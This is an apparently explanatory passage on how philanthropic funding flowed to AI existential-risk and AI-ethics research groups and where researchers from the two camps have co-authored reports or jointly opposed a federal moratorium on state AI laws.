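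It is easy to show that funding amplified arguments on the existential-risk side. According to Politico, Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $97 million in two grants and was almost its only funder. That is about fifteen times the known grants to DAIR, though the centre studies much besides existential risk. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* records that Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023, to be spent at the discretion of RAND's president. Like Ford's general support for DAIR, this money is hard to link to any conclusion. RAND said its rules prevent funders from influencing its findings, and AI Now says the same of its own rules.

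In later accusations, people have read too much into grants. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* notes that an online magazine, *The Argument*, took $1 million from Open Philanthropy and then published articles critical of AI companies. The grant was for journalism about abundance, progress and economic growth. Inferring that it shaped the AI articles is no more justified than attributing a paper's arguments to the Ford Foundation because Ford once helped cover a research group's general expenses.

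### Work done together

Despite the separation, people from both camps have co-authored documents. Yoshua Bengio led the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, whose authors included Hinton, Stuart Russell, Raji, Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor contributed again in 2026, along with Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-founded the Omidyar grantee Humane Intelligence, co-authored the 2025 *Singapore Consensus* on research priorities with Tegmark and Bengio. People from the two camps could therefore agree on a text about risks from AI, though they do not necessarily agree about extinction.

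In 2025 AI Now and the Future of Life Institute both opposed a proposal in Congress to stop American states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A state law can protect people from biased software or from a dangerous new model, so neither organisation had to accept the other's reasons.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which published Roytburg and Miller's study in its 2026 conference proceedings, now gives academics a place to meet. Roytburg and Miller praise the association for bringing the safety and ethics fields together, but point out that even its call for papers puts them in separate tracks.

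The donors have worked together less than the researchers have. Politico reported that in April 2023 a RAND researcher sent several people at Omidyar Network a confidential plan for licensing advanced AI. Packard contributed to the AI Safety Fund later that year. None of the 2025 or 2026 grants described earlier came jointly from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Humanity AI foundations.
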